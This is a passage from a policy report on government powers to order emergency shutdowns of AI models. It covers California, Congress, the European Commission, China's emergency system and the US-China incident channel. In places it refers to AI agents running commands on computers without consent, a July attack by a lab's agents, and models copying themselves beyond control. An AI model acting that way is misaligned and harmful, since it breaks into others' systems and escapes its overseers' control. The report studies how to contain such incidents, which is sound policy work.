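But the trigger depends on how the developer writes its claims. A vague case would produce few incidents, and a very detailed one could produce several a day, so the agency would have to review cases before release and send back the vague ones. Ortega also limits the proposal to models that the public can already use, so it might have missed most of the July attack, although the same method could in principle cover internal models. The agency coordinates containment, but the proposal's summary of its powers does not include ordering a developer to shut down a model.

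### Who could order a shutdown?

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would give the state emergency shutdown authority. They resulted from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 19 November, three members of Congress released the outline of a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act.

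| | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act outline | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No | No, and the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Trigger | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its model | A model poses "a serious and immediate danger" | Wherever "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides? | The state; the announcement names no official | The federal government; the announcement names no official | The Commission |
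| How long does an order last? | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | No fixed limit |
| Route of appeal | Not in the announcement | "Due process", without details | The EU's courts |

#### California

California would first require companies to develop containment protocols for shutting down their own models and to have those protocols verified. The state could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, a CalMatters story published by KQED, says the power would apply when a company refuses to act.

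Refusal is a sensible trigger because it is much easier to establish than danger. An official can ask a lab to end a run and record the time and the answer. The law would still have to cover a lab that does not respond, or one that agrees but takes days to find every copy, as OpenAI did in July. Treating failure to act within a fixed period, perhaps an hour, as refusal would deal with both.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers before January.

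#### Congress

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the federal power as "targeted emergency authority". An earlier bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July, is clearer about who decides. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, and a company that disobeyed would owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. This role in compelling companies could discourage labs from calling CISA.

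The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, focuses on audits and reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which set national standards to avoid rules that vary by state. The bill's sponsors updated it in November to add penalties for near misses and an Office of AI Security, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers.

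None of this is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the floor. Congress could also undo what California does. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum standard and let states go further.

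#### The European Commission

The Commission's power is a product-safety power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the Act requires only that these harsher measures be necessary and appropriate, not that an evaluation has raised such concern. A developer that does not comply faces the same fines as one that fails to report.

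The usual procedure is slow for an emergency. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision. If the matter is urgent, the Commission can decide first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in court, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

Taking a model off the European market would stop companies in Europe from buying access to it. It would not stop a test on the developer's own computers in California, where the July attack started. It also would not affect a thief, who would not be selling the model. The Commission's powers are best suited to a model that turns out to be dangerous in ordinary use, where a delay of days may be tolerable.

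### The argument over emergency authority

The Bureau of AI points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the published summaries do not explain what evidence would meet them. An official who has to interpret these words quickly may act too early or wait too long. A narrower law could list observable facts. For example, it might apply when a model is running commands on computers without their owners' consent and the developer has not stopped it within an hour of being asked. A narrow list will miss dangers nobody foresaw, so legislators could keep a general clause for them but require two senior officials to sign any order made under it.

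#### Political abuse

AI policy is partisan. Newsom's announcement accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". A governor or president could threaten to shut down a model because of its answers about an election, or to punish a company whose executives back the other side. Narrow triggers also reduce this risk, since a law limited to unauthorised access and physical danger would give no grounds for an order about what a model writes.

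According to Anthropic, the government issued its June order against the company after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order later that month without publishing it. Critics of shutdown powers can cite this secrecy, while supporters can reply that the government already has a crude way to take a model offline, and that a proper law would at least require reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal.

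Automatic expiry is the most common safeguard. A federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for only 14 days. But expiry works poorly when the official who issued the order can renew it. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept extending the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A shutdown order should therefore expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

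Court review has to be fast to be useful, because a lab that is shut down could lose a large share of its customers in a month. Aviation provides a model. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency existed. The board must rule within five days, and the suspension stays in force during the review. For AI, the judge would need technical advice from someone other than the lab or the agency, and much of the evidence might be classified. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, so review would probably stop arbitrary orders more reliably than mistaken ones.

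#### Harm to people who depend on the model

Shutting down an AI model can disrupt the people who rely on it as well as reduce the company's revenue. A hospital may use the model to sort test results, and a security team may be using it to fight off an intruder. The Bureau of AI calls a shutdown order whose effects nobody has mapped "a paper control" and advises companies to record in advance what would break if each system went down.

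The best protection is an order that covers only what it must. If agents in one test are attacking a company, the state can order the lab to end that test and leave the public service running. Shutting down the public service too makes sense only if the same model is likely to behave the same way when customers use it. If a full shutdown is unavoidable, a list of exempt customers prepared in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would keep emergency services connected.

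#### Orders that nobody has practised

A legal power to order a shutdown is also useless if the shutdown fails, as OpenAI's automatic one did in September. California's plan to verify companies' containment protocols addresses this if the verifier watches a real shutdown instead of just reading a description of one. The Bureau of AI recommends a tabletop exercise followed by a live drill where feasible, with a record of who can disable each system, how long it takes and what else stops working.

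The government also needs to practise its part. The state's duty officer should send a mock order to a lab on a weekend night and time how long a test agent takes to stop. The lab would have to check that the order is genuine, and its lawyers would want to read it. The drill would show whether the company has authorised its engineers to comply without waiting for the lawyers.

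## China's National Emergency Response Plan and the channel with Washington

China responds to floods, industrial accidents and epidemics through a single national emergency system, and in February 2025 its leaders added AI to the dangers officials must watch for. China's rules for AI companies still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has published procedures for using it.

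### Who responds to an emergency in China

China built its present emergency response system after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The main law is the Emergency Response Law of 2007, which the legislature revised in 2024. The text published by Xinhua in 2024 covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents, such as terrorism and riots. Its chapters deal in turn with prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

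The law grades the first three types into four levels, from ordinary to especially serious, according to the harm they do and the area they affect. The county government must act immediately and report to the level above, or directly to a higher level if necessary. A city normally takes charge of more serious incidents, and a province takes charge of those at the two highest levels. The central leadership steps in when an emergency crosses provincial borders or is too much for one province to handle. Each type has a lead department, such as the National Health Commission for epidemics.

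Incident command puts a temporary commander in charge, whereas China relies on the officials who already run the affected area. Relying on local officials suits a flood better than an AI emergency, which could span several provinces. A lab in Hangzhou might run its model in a data centre in Guizhou, and the victim might be a hospital in Shanghai. The central government would probably have to take over almost from the start.

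### What changed in February 2025

The new National Emergency Response Plan replaced one that was nearly 20 years old. It names AI security alongside earthquakes, network data security and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). At a study session three days after the plan came out, the Communist Party's Politburo classed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention and food safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

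The change is narrow because the plan's definitions of the four types of emergency, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, do not mention AI. They list cybersecurity and data security incidents under accidents, so a model that broke into other people's computers would probably count as a cybersecurity accident. A criminal using a stolen model might instead cause a "social security" incident, to which the law's four levels do not apply.

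It is also unclear which department would lead. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services and has a strong claim, but so do the industry ministry and the police. They could lose the first hours of an emergency deciding who leads.

### Rules in force and a proposal

Zhang and colleagues first published their paper in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They found that China requires safety assessments and incident reports but has done little to prepare for a catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that copies itself beyond anyone's control. The table compares their proposals with the existing rules. The guidance in the third column comes mainly from emergency guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025.

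| Phase | Binding rules | Official guidance | Proposals by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Register public AI services and pass a security assessment | Prepare for emergencies before they happen | Link safeguards to dangerous abilities; share threat information; set up contacts between labs and officials |
| Monitoring and warning | General duties under cybersecurity law | Monitor a model's inputs and outputs automatically | Test regularly for dangerous abilities; have cloud providers look for models copying themselves |
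| Response and rescue | Stop illegal content and report it | Grade the incident and act quickly | Restrict public and internal access to a dangerous model; report the incident |
| Recovery | Officials review the causes of an emergency | Companies assess their own response | Investigate without assigning blame; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address the dangers of frontier models, though the contacts and procedures they establish could later serve that purpose.

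Zhang and colleagues propose imposing safety requirements on developers through the registration system. To register a model, a company would have to adopt a frontier safety framework like those of the American labs. The framework would name several dangerous abilities that the model does not yet have, and the safeguards the company would add if a later model acquired them. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, possibly a set that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. Regulators could add these requirements to an existing standard, and the legislature could put them in a future AI law.

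Voluntary promises have not achieved this. Three Chinese companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, but none had done so when the paper appeared. Some Western companies also broke the promise, and eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing.

However, registration applies only to services for the public, so a lab could use a model internally for months without registering it. The proposal also concentrates on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, and they do not specify who would order a cloud provider to cut off a model at night.

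#### Official steps in 2026

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that mention AI risk monitoring took effect in January 2026. In March, a draft of the new five-year plan called for refining AI regulation further but gave no details, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

Regulators had a more practical test early in the year, when OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national CERT warned that the agent could misread instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut them down at the first sign of danger.

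The regulators responded quickly to a fairly small problem. Their response is weak evidence that China can act where other countries cannot, because they were mainly restricting software in state-controlled offices. CISA did much the same in the United States during the SolarWinds attack.

### Central power and hidden bad news

China's advantage over a voluntary system would be greatest if a company refused to act. American officials might spend hours looking for a law that lets them stop the company's model. Chinese officials could probably just order the company to stop it, and they have taken much more drastic steps before. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. In January 2020, it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, eight hours after announcing the decision. The Xinjiang shutdown also shows how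 a government can use such powers against its own population.

But a central government can act only on what it knows, and the order in Wuhan came after weeks of delay. After officials in Beijing hid SARS cases in 2003, the government built an online system for hospitals to report infections directly to the national disease control centre. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Wuhan's health officials had kept hospitals from using it properly for the first Covid cases because they wanted to control the information. Police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that a local government could release such information only with permission, so some of the delay may have come from the central rules.

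A flood in Zhengzhou in July 2021 exposed similar problems. A central government investigation found that city officials had concealed or delayed reporting 139 deaths. They had also waited for the weather service's fifth red alert before moving to the highest level of response, even though a plan was already in place.

Local governments in China compete to attract AI companies, so an official who had backed a lab would have a reason to play down its accident. A direct line from the lab's engineers to a national office would help, but only if they could use it without fear of punishment. Warnings can also get lost without anyone hiding them, as happened inside OpenAI before the July attack.

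Chinese regulators punish companies for reporting late. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a serious flaw in Log4j and told the software's maintainers. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not promptly informing the government too. Such penalties should make companies report earlier, but foreign security researchers worry that Chinese intelligence agencies can exploit the reported flaws before anyone fixes them.

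An order to stop a model may not work even if the company obeys immediately, because many leading Chinese models have openly published weights. Z.ai, for example, could not have switched off the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran on its own machines, even if Beijing had told it to.

### The agreement with Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone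 more than two years since the Geneva talks without an official dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks again. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Excluding export controls was sensible because a dispute over chips could otherwise delay an urgent warning.

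Both governments announced the channel after the summit in Washington later that week. The White House's statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two terms presumably mean the same thing, but neither statement defines an incident. The table lists the few details the governments have made public.

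| | What they have announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | "Serious incidents", in Bessent's description | A definition or a list of examples |
| Who decides to send it, and who answers? | Nobody | A duty office in each country |
| What can they stop? | Nothing; the channel is for alerts | Any promise to stop a model or preserve evidence |
| How fast? | The channel is "direct" | A deadline for sending an alert and for replying |

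Treasury Secretary Bessent was to lead the American side of the wider dialogue, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Treasury is an odd choice to answer emergency calls, since CISA and the FBI already take reports of cyber incidents at night. By early December, neither government appeared to have said who would staff the channel or whether anyone had used it.

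#### What November added

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

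The military agreement could reduce the risk of war, but it does not help a duty officer reporting a runaway model. Bessent's account of the meeting included no procedures for the channel. It is also unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place separately from the summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two presidents as far apart on international rules, which makes a modest technical agreement more realistic than a treaty.

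#### What a useful alert would contain

Suppose AI agents from an American lab break into a Chinese power company. The Chinese see an attack from American servers and have no reason to believe it is an accident. An expert quoted in AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

An American official who called to say that nobody ordered the attack would sound much like an official covering up a deliberate one. A better message would give the times of the intrusion, the server addresses, the steps the lab had taken to stop its agents and an engineer's phone number. The power company could check the times and addresses against its own logs and see whether the activity stopped when the lab said it had.

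The lab might object that the message would reveal how its agents got in, and Chinese hackers could use the same flaw elsewhere. It could leave out the method at first and tell the power company which machines to isolate. This would slow the repair, but the warning could go out at once.

The channel would be least useful after a theft of model weights. If American officials suspected Chinese intelligence of the theft, they would be reluctant to tell Beijing how much they knew.

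### What the military hotlines show

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and between their defence ministries since 2008, but contact has often failed when it was most needed. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

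China has also withdrawn from military talks to show displeasure. It suspended several in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. China could suspend an AI channel in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that none was coming. The two men had known each other for years, which probably helped more than the communications equipment did.

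The arrangements between Washington and Moscow are a better model. Their hotline dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators tested it every hour. A 1971 agreement required each government to warn the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create centres that exchange notices in fixed formats, and the American one has staff on duty around the clock.

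An AI channel could copy most of this at little expense. The two countries could agree on a one-page form, a short list of incidents that require a message, and a rule that the duty officer must acknowledge each message within 30 minutes, even if the leaders have not decided what to say. A regular test message would show whether the channel is staffed. China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could include a promise to keep answering during political disputes, though either government could break that promise.

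### Using international bodies

A line between two capitals would not reach the other countries where copies of a model might be running. Chatham House suggests giving existing organisations a role because governments in a crisis tend to activate arrangements they already have. Its proposals include the following:

- The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.
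- The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders.
- The international network of AI safety institutes could host teams of technical experts who help affected countries.
- Governments could use Interpol to coordinate their responses.

These bodies could get information to more countries, but they have little power to stop anything. Interpol, for example, can pass a request to a national police force but cannot make a data centre disconnect a customer. Chatham House also concedes that large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, so it recommends that the expert teams start among allies who already share intelligence. That is practical, but it could leave out China, which was not a founding member of the institutes' network. National CERTs may be a quicker way to include China, because its CERT already belongs to the worldwide forum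 of response teams.

Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. There is a good precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines in 1985 on what a country should tell others after a nuclear accident. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. But negotiators could build on them, and governments adopted a binding convention five months after the accident. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation could harm another state.
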